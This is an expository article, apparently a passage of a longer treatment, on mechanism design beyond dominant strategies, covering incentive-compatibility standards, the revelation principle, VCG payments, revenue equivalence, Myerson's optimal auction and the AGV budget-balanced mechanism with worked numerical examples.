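# Mechanism design beyond dominant strategies: why it is harder and how the difficulty is measured

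## Mechanisms, private information and three standards of truthfulness

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to the rules of a game. An auctioneer, a government or a market operator wants to make a decision that depends on what people privately know, usually how much each possible outcome is worth to them. People will reveal this information only if the rules make it in their interest to do so. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the field to papers that Leonid Hurwicz published in 1960 and 1972. Economists have since applied mechanism design to auctions, public works, regulation and taxation.

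In the most convenient case, the rules give every participant a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. The designer then hardly needs to consider what participants believe about each other. For many goals, no such rules exist, and the designer has to settle for an equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is best given what they expect the others to do. The outcome then depends on participants' beliefs and on their ability to work out the equilibrium. Economists and computer scientists can now say with some precision how much difficulty this adds, and for whom.

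### A one-item auction

Suppose a seller has one painting and several bidders. Each bidder's *type* is their private information, here a single number giving what the painting is worth to them. The *prior* is the probability distribution from which the types are drawn, and a common prior is one that everybody shares and knows. A *mechanism* consists of the messages that participants may send (bids, in this case) and a rule that turns the messages into an outcome and payments. A mechanism is *direct* if each participant's only message is a report of their type. Utility is *quasilinear*, meaning that a bidder's payoff equals the value of the outcome minus the payment. The *decision rule* is the function from types to outcomes that the designer wants to implement. A natural one here is to give the painting to whoever values it most, which maximises *welfare*, the sum of everyone's values, excluding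 payments.

In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Alice values a painting at 100, and let p be the highest bid among her rivals. She cannot change p. Her bid only determines whether she buys at that price, which she does if she bids above p and does not if she bids below it. She wants to buy when p is below 100 and not when it is above 100, and bidding exactly 100 achieves both. Bidding 120 would change the result only when p is between 100 and 120, and she would then pay more than the painting is worth to her. At p = 110, for example, she would lose 10. Bidding 80 would change the result only when p is between 80 and 100, and she would then miss a purchase she wanted. This reasoning holds whatever the rivals' reasons for their bids, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy.

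In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. The first step of the argument fails because Alice's bid now sets the price she pays. Bidding 100 earns her nothing whether she wins or loses. If the highest rival bid is 60, she should bid slightly more than 60, and if it is 90, slightly more than 90. No single bid is best against both, so she has no dominant strategy. She has to estimate what the others will bid, while they estimate what she will bid. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* shows that with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for each to bid half their value.

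The second-price idea extends far beyond paintings, to any decision with quasilinear utility. The general version carries the names of William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves (VCG). Participants report a value for every possible outcome, and the designer picks the outcome a with the highest total reported value. Write W₋ᵢ(x) for the total value that everyone except participant i reports for outcome x, and let b be the outcome that makes W₋ᵢ largest. Participant i then pays

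pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(b) − W₋ᵢ(a),

which is the harm that i's presence does to the others. In the painting auction the winner deprives the others of an item that the runner-up values at the second-highest bid, and so pays that bid, while losers change nothing and pay nothing. The proof of truthfulness takes two lines. Participant i's payoff is i's own true value for a, plus W₋ᵢ(a), minus W₋ᵢ(b). The last term does not depend on i's report, and the first two add up to total welfare, which the designer maximises correctly if i tells the truth. Any other amount that ignores i's report could take the place of W₋ᵢ(b) without disturbing this reasoning. That freedom becomes important when the designer has to balance a budget.

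### Dominant, ex post and Bayesian

Three standards of truthfulness recur throughout the subject. To state them, let a strategy sᵢ tell participant i which message to send for each type tᵢ, let the subscript −i stand for everybody except i, and write uᵢ(tᵢ; m) for i's payoff when i's type is tᵢ and the participants send messages m. The prescribed strategies are *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC) if, for every participant i,

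uᵢ(tᵢ; sᵢ(tᵢ), m₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ; mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) for every tᵢ, every mᵢ and every m₋ᵢ.

They are *ex post incentive compatible* (EPIC) if

uᵢ(tᵢ; sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ; mᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)) for every tᵢ, every mᵢ and every t₋ᵢ.

And they are *Bayesian incentive compatible* (BIC) if

E[uᵢ(tᵢ; sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[uᵢ(tᵢ; mᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ))] for every tᵢ and every mᵢ,

where E is the average over the others' types under the prior, given tᵢ.

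All three standards cover every type of participant i and every deviation, but they differ in what they assume about the other participants. DSIC must hold for all messages the others could send, including senseless ones. EPIC must hold for all types the others could have, but it assumes that they follow their prescribed strategies. BIC makes the same assumption but only has to hold on average over those types, so a participant may regret a message afterwards. In the uniform first-price auction, for example, a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4. If the rival's value turns out to be 0.2, the rival has bid 0.1, and the winner has paid almost 0.3 more than necessary. Bidding half one's value is still best on average, so the auction meets the Bayesian standard but fails the ex post one. Strategies that satisfy the Bayesian inequality for every participant form a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*. DSIC implies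 EPIC, and EPIC implies BIC under every prior.

With private values, where a person's payoff depends on the outcome and on their own type alone, DSIC and EPIC coincide in a direct mechanism. Every report that a rival could make is the truthful report of some type, so covering all the others' types already covers all their messages. (If the painting's worth to Alice depended on what Bob knew about its authenticity, this would fail: Bob's lie and Bob's true type could then both affect her payoff.)

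When participants speak in turn, a mechanism can be EPIC without being DSIC even with private values, because a later speaker can react to what an earlier one has said. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*. Alice and Bob take part in a second-price auction with whole-number values from 1 to 10. Alice announces her value first, Bob hears it, and then Bob announces his. If Bob is truthful, his number does not depend on hers, so truth is Alice's best reply whatever his value, and the auction is EPIC. But suppose Bob instead says 1 unless Alice has said 8, in which case he says 9. If Alice's true value is 8, she loses by telling the truth, whereas by saying 9 she wins, pays 1 and gains 7, so truth is not a dominant strategy. Bob's plan does nothing for Bob, and Rubinstein and colleagues describe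 it as crazy. EPIC may therefore be enough for a designer who trusts participants to look after their own interests, but a designer who does not want to rely on that needs DSIC.

### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* reduces the search for the best mechanism to direct mechanisms in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Without it, the search would have to cover mechanisms of any form, including those with many rounds, unusual messages or hidden information. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, soon extended it to Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

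To prove this, let M be any mechanism and s any Bayes–Nash equilibrium of it. We construct a direct mechanism that collects reported types, computes the message s prescribes for each participant's reported type, and runs M on those messages. If everyone except i reports truthfully, and i has type tᵢ but reports r, then i receives what sending sᵢ(r) would have brought in M. Since s is an equilibrium, no message in M gives i a higher expected payoff than sᵢ(tᵢ), so no report gives i a higher expected payoff than tᵢ. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and every profile of types leads to the same outcome and payments as before. So if no BIC direct mechanism carries out a given decision rule, no mechanism can do so in Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

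This is hard to fault mathematically, but it hides some drawbacks. One is that the auctioneer needs to know the prior. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) works through the direct version of a first-price auction, in which the auctioneer converts each reported value into the equilibrium bid and then applies the first-price rule. For two bidders with uniformly distributed values, this means halving the reports. Halving is right only for that prior. If the rival's value is nearly always below 0.2, a bidder with value 0.8 who reports truthfully pays 0.4, whereas a report of 0.2 wins almost as often and costs 0.1. The rules of an ordinary first-price auction don't depend on a distribution, because bidders use their own knowledge to decide how far below their values to bid. In the direct version, the auctioneer needs that knowledge instead.

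*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) states that the revelation principle does not hold for mechanisms meant to perform well under many priors, because the strategies that the designer would have to simulate depend on the prior. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) shows that the principle survives an unknown prior exactly when every prior the designer considers gives each type the same beliefs about the others' types. Otherwise, one can choose payoffs so that the same type prefers to tell the truth under one prior and to lie under another.

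The other drawback is message length, since a type may be very large. In an auction of 30 different items, a bidder may have a separate value for each of more than a billion combinations, and a direct mechanism requires the bidder to report them all. Nisan points out that a mechanism with several rounds can greatly reduce this burden by collecting only the information it needs. The proof also assumes that reporting a type does not lower a player's payoff, and it can fail when this is false. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a study of games in which computation lowers players' payoffs, describes how truthful reporting stops being an equilibrium if sending the whole type lowers a player's payoff by more than the player gains from the report.

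The principle also preserves only the one equilibrium that the designer started from. The new mechanism may have others, with worse outcomes.

### Why designers give up dominance

Dominant strategies make behaviour easy to predict, but most of the economic literature does without them because of two negative results from the 1970s.

The first concerns voting without payments. Majority rule is DSIC when there are two candidates. With three candidates and plurality rule, a voter who ranks a above b above c and sees that a has no chance does better to vote for b. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if voters may hold any ranking, at least three alternatives can win, and no voter ever gains by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite. By the revelation principle, the theorem also covers mechanisms that ask for something other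 than a ranking. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences names this result among the reasons why economists turned to Bayesian mechanisms.

Payments offer a way around the voting theorem, as VCG shows, but they rarely balance the budget. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and three residents each value it at 40. Building it is efficient because its total value is 120. Any two residents together value it at only 80, so each of the three tips the decision and pays the missing 20. The treasury collects 60 and is 40 short. Other versions of the payment rule pay people instead of charging them. *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977) examines one that gives each person a subsidy equal to the sum of everyone else's announced values whenever the project goes ahead. For 1,000 people who each gain 1 from a project, the subsidies total 999,000. Green and Laffont propose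 asking only a random sample of the population, and they find that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. They also warn that any two people could enrich each other by both announcing enormous values, since dominance only prevents a person from gaining by lying alone.

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that the Groves payments are the only ones that make truth dominant and the outcome efficient. Holmstrom (1979) extended this uniqueness result to narrower sets of possible preferences, including all convex sets. The designer can therefore choose only the term in each person's payment that does not depend on that person's report, and a case with two people shows why this is not enough to close the gap. Suppose their net values for a project, t₁ and t₂, can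 each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Welfare under the efficient rule is W(t₁, t₂) = max(0, t₁ + t₂). Person 1 pays some amount h₁(t₂) minus what person 2 gets from the decision, and person 2 pays h₂(t₁) minus what person 1 gets. For the two payments to cancel, h₁(t₂) + h₂(t₁) must equal W(t₁, t₂) for every pair of values. Any such sum has the same total over the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as over (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Welfare totals 2 over the first two pairs and 0 over the other two, so no choice of h₁ and h₂ makes the payments cancel for every pair.

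The problem gets worse if the rule must also leave nobody worse off than under the status quo (*individual rationality*). No efficient DSIC rule can then work without outside money, even if the designer may throw a surplus away. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, measures the severity of this impossibility by what the designer would have to learn to escape it. For two neighbours in a boundary dispute, it is enough to know that the largest possible joint gain, if there is one, lies between r/2 and r for some known r. With ten parties, the range narrows to between 0.9r and r. If the payments must cancel exactly, the designer must know the exact size of the gain. This is a lot to know about other people's private values. The Bayesian standard instead requires knowledge of the prior, but truth-telling then has to be best only on average.

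### Whose task, and how hard

Some of the difficulties ahead are computational. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of length 60, an algorithm that takes the square of the length needs 3,600 steps, while one that takes two to the power of the length needs more than a billion billion. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. That class includes many scheduling, packing and routing problems, so computer scientists treat NP-hardness as a strong sign that no fast exact method will be found. Finding the highest of n bids is easy, but VCG needs the welfare-maximising division of the items, which is NP-hard to find in general when there are many items and bidders want combinations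 of them.

The designer and the participants share the work in a mechanism, and changing the standard of truthfulness can reduce the work for some while adding to it for others. Participants have to choose a strategy, which is trivial if truth-telling is dominant but may otherwise require solving for an equilibrium. Either the designer or the participants have to know the prior. The designer has to compute a good mechanism, and then the outcome and payments for each set of messages. Participants and designer also have to exchange those messages, and *The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) measures this communication in bits.

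## The payoff formula and revenue equivalence

When types are single numbers, an auction without dominant strategies is much easier to analyse. The rule for who wins and the payoff of the lowest type determine what every bidder earns and pays on average, whatever the form of the auction. Myerson (1981) proved this in *Optimal Auction Design* and used it to find the auction that earns a seller the most.

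### From truthfulness to a formula

Take one item and one of its bidders, whose type t lies between a lowest value a and a highest value b. The other bidders' types are independent of t. By the revelation principle, it is enough to study direct mechanisms in which everybody reports truthfully. Let Q(s) be the bidder's chance of winning after reporting s, and let T(s) be her expected payment, both averaged over the others' types. Q is her *interim* chance of winning, since at this stage she knows her own type and nobody else's. If she tells the truth, her expected payoff is

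U(t) = tQ(t) − T(t).

If she reports s instead, she wins as often as an honest bidder of type s and pays the same on average, but each win is worth t − s more to her. Her payoff from the lie is therefore U(s) + (t − s)Q(s), and the BIC condition becomes

U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)Q(s) for every t and s.

The same inequality with t and s exchanged stops type s from reporting t. For s below t, the two together give

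(t − s)Q(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)Q(t).

It follows at once that Q(s) ≤ Q(t), so the interim chance of winning can never fall as the type rises. To get the payoff, divide the range from a to t into small steps of equal width. Over each step, U rises by at least the width times Q at the lower end, and by at most the width times Q at the upper end. Over the whole range, the totals of these two bounds differ by the width times Q(t) − Q(a), which is at most one width. As the steps shrink, both totals approach the area under Q, and so

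U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr.

Economists call this the payoff formula or the envelope formula. It holds even if Q is not continuous. For example, if a shop sells to one customer at a fixed price of 0.6, Q jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.6, and the formula correctly gives a customer with value t above 0.6 a payoff of t − 0.6.

The converse also holds. Suppose Q never falls and U satisfies the formula. For s below t, U(t) − U(s) is the area under Q between s and t. Q is at least Q(s) there, so the area is at least (t − s)Q(s), which is the BIC condition. For s above t, Q is at most Q(s) between t and s, and the same condition follows. A single-parameter mechanism is therefore BIC exactly when the interim chance of winning never falls as the type rises and the interim payoff equals the lowest type's payoff plus the integral of that chance. Individual rationality then requires only that U(a) is not negative.

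With private values, the same algebra covers DSIC if one holds the rivals' reports fixed instead of averaging over them. For every set of rival reports, a bidder's chance of winning must then never fall as their own report rises. If the rule does not randomise, this chance jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, and if losers pay nothing, a winner must pay exactly that threshold. In a second-price auction, the threshold is the highest rival bid. BIC is weaker because it allows a higher report to lose the item against some rival reports, provided that it wins at least as often on average.

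### The revenue equivalence theorem

Rearranging the formula gives the expected payment of each type:

T(t) = tQ(t) − U(a) − ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr.

The right-hand side depends on the auction's rules only through the chance of winning and the lowest type's payoff. If two auctions have equilibria that agree on these, every type pays the same on average in both, and the seller earns the same expected revenue. This is the *revenue equivalence theorem*. Klemperer (1999) recounts in *Auction Theory* that William Vickrey found special cases in 1961, and that twenty years later Myerson and the team of Riley and Samuelson proved general versions at about the same time.

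The theorem assumes that types are independent. Otherwise, a liar and an honest bidder who send the same report would have different beliefs about their rivals, and the first step of the derivation would fail. Bidders must be risk neutral, so that only the average payment matters to them, and they must be able to pay what the rules demand. The two equilibria must allocate the item in the same way. The lowest type must also expect the same payoff in both, because a seller could otherwise change revenue through an attendance fee or a subsidy without changing who wins. Finally, the possible types must fill an interval. If a single customer values an item at either 0 or 1, a seller who charges 0.3 or 0.9 sells only to the higher type, and the lower type's payoff is zero at both prices, but revenue is three times as high at 0.9.

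The theorem does not require two conditions that people often associate with it. Bidders need not be alike, although being alike usually ensures that the bidder with the highest value wins a first-price auction. Klemperer notes that values need not be private either. The result also holds when a bidder's value depends on what others know, as long as each bidder's information is independent of everyone else's.

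*A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) gives a version of revenue equivalence for private values. If the bidder with the highest value always wins, and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to pay nothing, then expected revenue equals the expected second-highest value. With symmetric bidders, this covers the first-price and second-price auctions, the ascending (English) auction, the descending (Dutch) auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, and the all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids too. A seller in this setting gains no revenue from dropping the dominant-strategy requirement unless that changes who gets the item.

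### Solving the first-price auction

The theorem can also be used to find equilibrium bids without working out anyone's best reply. Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniform between 0 and 1, and the bidder with the higher value wins. A bidder with value v beats the rival with probability v, so Q(v) = v. A bidder with value 0 earns nothing, so by the formula a bidder with value v has an expected payoff of v²/2. The expected value of winning is v × Q(v) = v², so the expected payment is v² − v²/2 = v²/2. In a first-price auction, a bidder pays their bid only if they win, so the expected payment is also v times the bid. The bid is therefore v/2, which matches the equilibrium Nisan gives.

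We guessed that the bidder with the higher value wins, and this is true when everyone bids half their value. Because Q rises and the payoff satisfies the formula, no bidder gains by bidding as some other type would. A bid above 1/2 wins no more often than a bid of 1/2 and costs more. The bids are therefore an equilibrium. The calculation is shorter for an all-pay auction, because bidders always pay what they bid, so the bid equals the expected payment, v²/2.

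The average of v² for a uniform value is 1/3, so each bidder pays half that, 1/6, on average, and the seller earns 1/3 from the two bidders. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and the first-price winner pays half of it, or 1/3 on average. The second-price winner pays the lower value, which also averages 1/3. A winner with value 0.8 pays 0.4 in the first-price auction. In the second-price auction, the same winner pays an amount that is uniform between 0 and 0.8, which also averages 0.4. For n such bidders, Shah's *CSC304 Lecture 10* gives the equilibrium first-price bid as (n − 1)/n times the value and the revenue in both formats as (n − 1)/(n + 1).

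### The auction that earns the most

To raise more than 1/3, the seller has to change who gets the item. Myerson's method is to write revenue in terms of the allocation alone. Let F(t) be the probability that a bidder's type is at most t, and f(t) its density. The average of T(t) over the bidder's types is

∫ [tQ(t) − ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr] f(t) dt − U(a).

In the double integral, Q(r) counts once for every type above r, and those types have total probability 1 − F(r). The double integral therefore equals ∫ Q(r)(1 − F(r)) dr, and the bidder's expected payment becomes

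∫ Q(t) c(t) f(t) dt − U(a), where c(t) = t − (1 − F(t))/f(t).

The quantity c(t) is the bidder's *virtual value*. The seller's expected revenue is the expected virtual value of whoever wins, minus the payoffs that the lowest types receive. The best choice is to leave the lowest types with nothing and to give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to keep it if all virtual values are negative. (If the seller also values the item, that value takes the place of zero.)

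The subtraction reflects the cost of selling to a low type. If type t wins more often, every higher type could gain more by imitating t, so the seller has to leave all of them a larger payoff to get them to report truthfully. Klemperer, following Bulow and Roberts, interprets the virtual value as a monopolist's marginal revenue. A shop that posts price p to one customer sells with probability q = 1 − F(p) and earns pq on average. To sell slightly more often, it must lower the price for every type of customer. The derivative of pq with respect to q is p − (1 − F(p))/f(p), which is the virtual value at p.

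For a uniform value between 0 and 1, F(t) = t and f(t) = 1, so c(t) = 2t − 1, which is negative when t is below 1/2. Since c rises with t, the bidder with the highest value also has the highest virtual value, and the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a *reserve price* of 1/2, below which the seller refuses to sell. With two bidders, both values fall below 1/2 with probability 1/4, and the seller earns nothing. With probability 1/2, exactly one bidder's value is above the reserve, and that bidder pays 1/2. With probability 1/4, both values are above it, and the average price is 2/3. Expected revenue is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, compared with 4/12 in the auction without a reserve. Expected welfare falls from 8/12 to 7/12 because the seller sometimes keeps an item that a bidder wants. The bidders' combined expected payoff falls from 4/12 to 2/12.

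A first-price auction with the same reserve also earns 5/12. The formula gives the new equilibrium bid as v/2 + 1/(8v) for values of at least 1/2, which rises from 1/2 to 5/8. The optimal reserve does not depend on the number of bidders. Even with a single uniform bidder, the seller's best price is 1/2, for an expected revenue of 1/4.

When bidders' values are drawn from different distributions, the optimal auction may not award the item to the bidder with the highest value. Suppose a weak bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and a strong bidder's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2t − 1 and 2t − 2, so a weak bidder at 0.8 beats a strong bidder at 1.2 and pays 0.7, the lowest report that would still have won. This handicap discourages the strong bidder from pretending to have a low value. Myerson also treats priors for which the virtual value falls over some range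 of types. Awarding the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value would then break the requirement that Q never falls. His remedy, *ironing*, replaces the virtual value with a constant average over a suitable range, so that all types within it have the same priority.

Myerson searched for the best mechanism among all BIC ones, but the one he found is also DSIC when values are private. For symmetric bidders with a rising virtual value (economists call such priors *regular*), it is a second-price auction with a reserve. In his asymmetric and ironed versions too, raising a report never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, whatever the rivals report. The seller needs the prior to choose the reserve, but bidders don't need it to choose their reports. A seller who has the densities wrong loses some revenue, but Myerson points out that bidders still have reason to report honestly. So a seller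 with one item and bidders with independent private values loses no expected revenue by insisting on dominant strategies.

### When the assumptions fail

The equality between auction formats is fragile, and the direction in which it breaks depends on which assumption fails.

When bidders are risk averse, a first-price auction raises more revenue than a second-price auction. Bidding one's value is still dominant in the second-price auction. In the first-price auction, risk-averse bidders bid more than risk-neutral ones because they are more willing to accept a smaller gain for a better chance of winning. Suppose two bidders have independent values uniform on [0, 1], and each gets utility √x from a gain of x. If the rival bids a fixed fraction of value, the chance of winning is proportional to the bid b, so a bidder with value v maximises b√(v − b) by bidding b = 2v/3. Expected revenue in the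 first-price auction is then 4/9, up from 1/3 with risk-neutral bidders, while in the second-price auction it stays at 1/3. Klemperer explains that a risk-averse seller also prefers the first-price auction when bidders are risk neutral, because the average price is the same but varies less. Buyers may prefer it too, since they may also like the steadier price.

Budgets have a similar effect. Suppose both uniform bidders are risk neutral, each has 1/2 to spend, and the seller refuses bids above that amount. No first-price bid exceeded 1/2 before, so that auction still earns 1/3. In the second-price auction, everyone with a value above 1/2 now bids 1/2, and the expected price falls to 7/24. The allocation also changes, since a coin toss decides between two such bidders. Che and Gale (2006), in *Revenue comparisons for auctions when bidders have arbitrary types*, prove that the first-price auction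 earns more in a broad class of cases with risk aversion and financial constraints, including ones where bidders differ in both respects. They also prove revenue equivalence for risk-neutral bidders whose types do not fill an interval, if the highest bid wins and payments depend continuously on the bidder's own bid and the highest rival bid. If budgets are private information, a weaker form of the theorem can still hold under DSIC. Mu'alem (2014), in *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets*, finds conditions under which two payment rules for the same decision rule differ by a constant for each budget level, rather than by a single constant.

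Revenue equivalence still holds when bidders are asymmetric, but first-price and second-price auctions may no longer allocate the item in the same way, as the theorem requires. In the earlier example, one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 2. In the first-price equilibrium, the strong bidder faces weaker competition and bids further below its value. A strong bidder with a value of 1.2 bids about 0.49 and loses to a weak bidder with a value of 0.9, who bids about 0.55. Expected revenue is about 0.46 in the first-price auction and 5/12, or about 0.42, in the second-price auction. For some other pairs of distributions, the second-price auction earns more. This example has an exact solution, but finding the equilibrium of an asymmetric first-price auction is hard in general.

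When types are correlated, the argument fails at its first step. Two bidders who send the same report but have different types hold different beliefs about their rivals, so they expect different chances of winning and different payments. Milgrom and Weber study a form of positive correlation called *affiliation*. For two bidders whose types have joint density f, affiliation means f(x, y)f(x′, y′) ≥ f(x, y′)f(x′, y) whenever x′ ≥ x and y′ ≥ y. Roughly, a high type for one bidder makes high types for the others more likely.

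Affiliation favours the second-price auction over the first-price one. Consider a bidder who might imitate a slightly lower type. In a first-price auction, if she won, she would pay what that type pays. In a second-price auction the price depends on her rivals, who are likely to be stronger than those the lower type faces, so she would expect to pay more than that type does. This makes imitation less tempting, so the seller can leave bidders a smaller payoff. The gap in revenue may be small. If two private values between 0 and 1 have joint density (4/5)(1 + xy), the second-price auction earns about 0.373 and the first-price auction about 0.368.

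Milgrom and Weber find that the English auction earns at least as much as the second-price auction, and generally more when at least three bidders are unsure of their own values. Bidders who stay in can see when others drop out, which makes them less afraid of having overestimated the item. In the same model, a seller with private information about the item's quality raises the average price by always publishing it. If bidders are also risk averse, the two effects oppose each other, and Milgrom and Weber find no general ranking of the first- and second-price formats. Correlation can also let a seller who knows the prior extract the entire surplus with specially designed side bets, which neither standard format includes.

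### Types with several numbers

In an auction of several different items, a type is a list of values, so types have no single order from low to high along which the chance of winning could rise. The natural substitute is a condition on pairs of types. Let ℓ(t, s) be the value that type t gives up by reporting s, ignoring payments. Truthfulness requires payments P with P(t) − P(s) ≤ ℓ(t, s) for every pair. Adding the inequality for (t, s) to the one for (s, t) cancels the payments and gives ℓ(t, s) + ℓ(s, t) ≥ 0, a condition called *weak monotonicity*. In a single-parameter auction, this is the requirement that the chance of winning never falls as the bidder's value rises.

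With several parameters, a rule can pass this test for every pair of types and still have no payments that make it truthful. An example in Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy's *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?* (2021) contains three types x, y and z and three outcomes, with these values:

| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Outcome assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | −1 | a |
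| y | −1 | 0 | 1 | b |
| z | 1 | −1 | 0 | c |

Type x would gain 1 by getting b instead of a, and type y would lose 1 by getting a instead of b. These sum to zero, so the pair passes, as do the other two pairs. But no prices can keep all three types honest, because b would have to cost at least 1 more than a to deter x, c at least 1 more than b to deter y, and a at least 1 more than c to deter z.

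The right condition must therefore cover cycles of any length. A rule is *cyclically monotone* if the sum of ℓ around every finite cycle of types is at least zero. Rochet (1987), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context*, proved that suitable payments exist exactly when this holds. Adding up the truthfulness inequalities around a cycle shows that the condition is necessary. To show that it is sufficient, let ℓ(t, s) be the length of an arrow from type t to type s. Fix a type t₀ and let P(t) be the length of the shortest path from t to t₀. These lengths are finite because no cycle has negative length. A path from t to t₀ through s cannot be shorter than the shortest path, so P(t) ≤ ℓ(t, s) + P(s), as truthfulness requires. Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, extend the condition to preferences that are not quasilinear.

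Checking every cycle is a lot of work, but it is not always necessary for DSIC. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, reports a theorem by Saks and Yu that weak monotonicity is enough if the set of types is convex and the number of outcomes is finite. The theorem does not apply to the three-type example because its set of types is not convex. Nor does it carry over to BIC, because averaging over the others' types turns a finite set of outcomes into a continuum of probabilities. Müller, Perea and Wolf, in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, prove that the cycle test works for BIC with interim expectations in place of values. They also show that weak monotonicity plus *path independence* can replace the cycle test when sets of types are convex and values are linear in the bidder's own type.

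When types have several parameters, the payoff difference between two types is still an integral of winning chances, but the integral must be the same along every path between them, a condition called path independence. Suppose a bidder's values for two items, t₁ and t₂, each lie between 0 and 1, and the interim chances of getting them are (1 + t₁ − t₂)/3 and (1 + t₁ + t₂)/3. This rule is weakly monotone. Going from type (0, 0) to type (1, 1), the integral is 1/2 + 5/6 = 4/3 if t₁ rises first and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 if t₂ rises first. The same type cannot have two different payoffs, so no payments make the rule truthful. The integrals differ because a higher t₂ lowers the chance of getting the first item, while a higher t₁ raises the chance of getting the second. When the chances vary smoothly, path independence requires these two cross-effects to be equal.

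To check BIC, the designer examines one network of types for each participant, which has infinitely many points if the types are continuous. DSIC requires checking a separate network for every combination of the others' reports. With finitely many outcomes, though, each of these networks needs only one point per outcome, and on convex sets of types comparing pairs is enough.

Revenue equivalence extends to several parameters more easily than the payoff formula does. When the types form a convex set, a truthful allocation rule determines the payoff difference between any two types, so two payment rules for the same allocation can differ on average only by a constant. For DSIC in general, Mu'alem cites a test by Heydenreich and colleagues, in which revenue equivalence holds exactly when the shortest distance from any outcome to another in the network of outcomes is minus the shortest distance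 back. For the customer whose value is either 0 or 1, the distance is 1 from buying to not buying and 0 in the other direction. These distances sum to 1 rather than 0, so revenue equivalence fails, and the seller can choose a price from a range of width 1.

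## What Bayesian mechanisms gain and what they still cannot do

A group that has to finance its own decisions, unlike the seller of a single item, loses something by insisting on dominant strategies, because Groves payments rarely balance the budget. Under the Bayesian standard, the group can decide efficiently and balance its budget exactly.

### The expected-externality mechanism

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), achieved this by replacing the others' reported values in the Groves payments with an average under the prior. Kenneth Arrow published the same idea that year. Economists call the result the *expected-externality* or AGV mechanism.

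Suppose that n participants have independent types, and that the designer picks the efficient outcome for the reported types. Let gᵢ(tᵢ) be the total value that everyone except i can expect from this decision when i reports tᵢ, averaged over the others' types. Participant i receives gᵢ(tᵢ) and contributes an equal share of what each of the others receives, so i's net payment is

pᵢ = [sum of gⱼ(tⱼ) over all j ≠ i]/(n − 1) − gᵢ(tᵢ).

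The payments sum to zero because each gⱼ(tⱼ) is paid to j in equal shares by the other n − 1 agents. Agent i's report affects only two terms of i's payoff, the value i gets from the decision and gᵢ. If the others are honest, these terms add up to expected total welfare. The designer maximises welfare for every set of types when i tells the truth, so no other report can give i a higher expected payoff, and truth-telling is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. This is the VCG argument with averages in place of actual reports. It fails if the others lie, because gᵢ is calculated on the assumption that they are honest.

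The two neighbours with net values t₁ and t₂ between −1 and 1, for whom no Groves payments balance, make a convenient example. Let both values be uniform. If person 1 reports t₁, the project goes ahead when t₂ is at least −t₁, and person 2's expected value from it is g(t₁) = (1 − t₁²)/4. Person 1 therefore pays person 2 the amount

g(t₂) − g(t₁) = (t₁² − t₂²)/4,

which is negative if person 2 feels more strongly. With t₁ = 0.8 and t₂ = −0.4, the project goes ahead and person 1 pays 0.12. As a check on truthfulness, a person with value t who reports r gets the project with probability (1 + r)/2 and expects t(1 + r)/2 + (1 − r²)/4, less a constant. The derivative with respect to r is (t − r)/2, so the best report is r = t.

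Person 2 ends up with −0.4 + 0.12 = −0.28 and would have preferred the status quo. Once a person knows their own value t, they expect (1 + t)²/4 − 1/6, which is negative for values below about −0.18 and reaches −1/6 at t = −1. Both neighbours would sign up before learning their values, when each expects to gain 1/6, but a neighbour who already knew their value was below about −0.18 would refuse. The mechanism therefore satisfies individual rationality ex ante but not interim.

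Choosing different payments does not help. By the payoff formula, a person of type t expects (1 + t)²/4 more than the lowest type under any efficient BIC mechanism. This difference averages 1/3 per person, or 2/3 for two people, but the project creates expected welfare of only 1/3. With a balanced budget, the expected payoffs of the two lowest types must therefore sum to −1/3.

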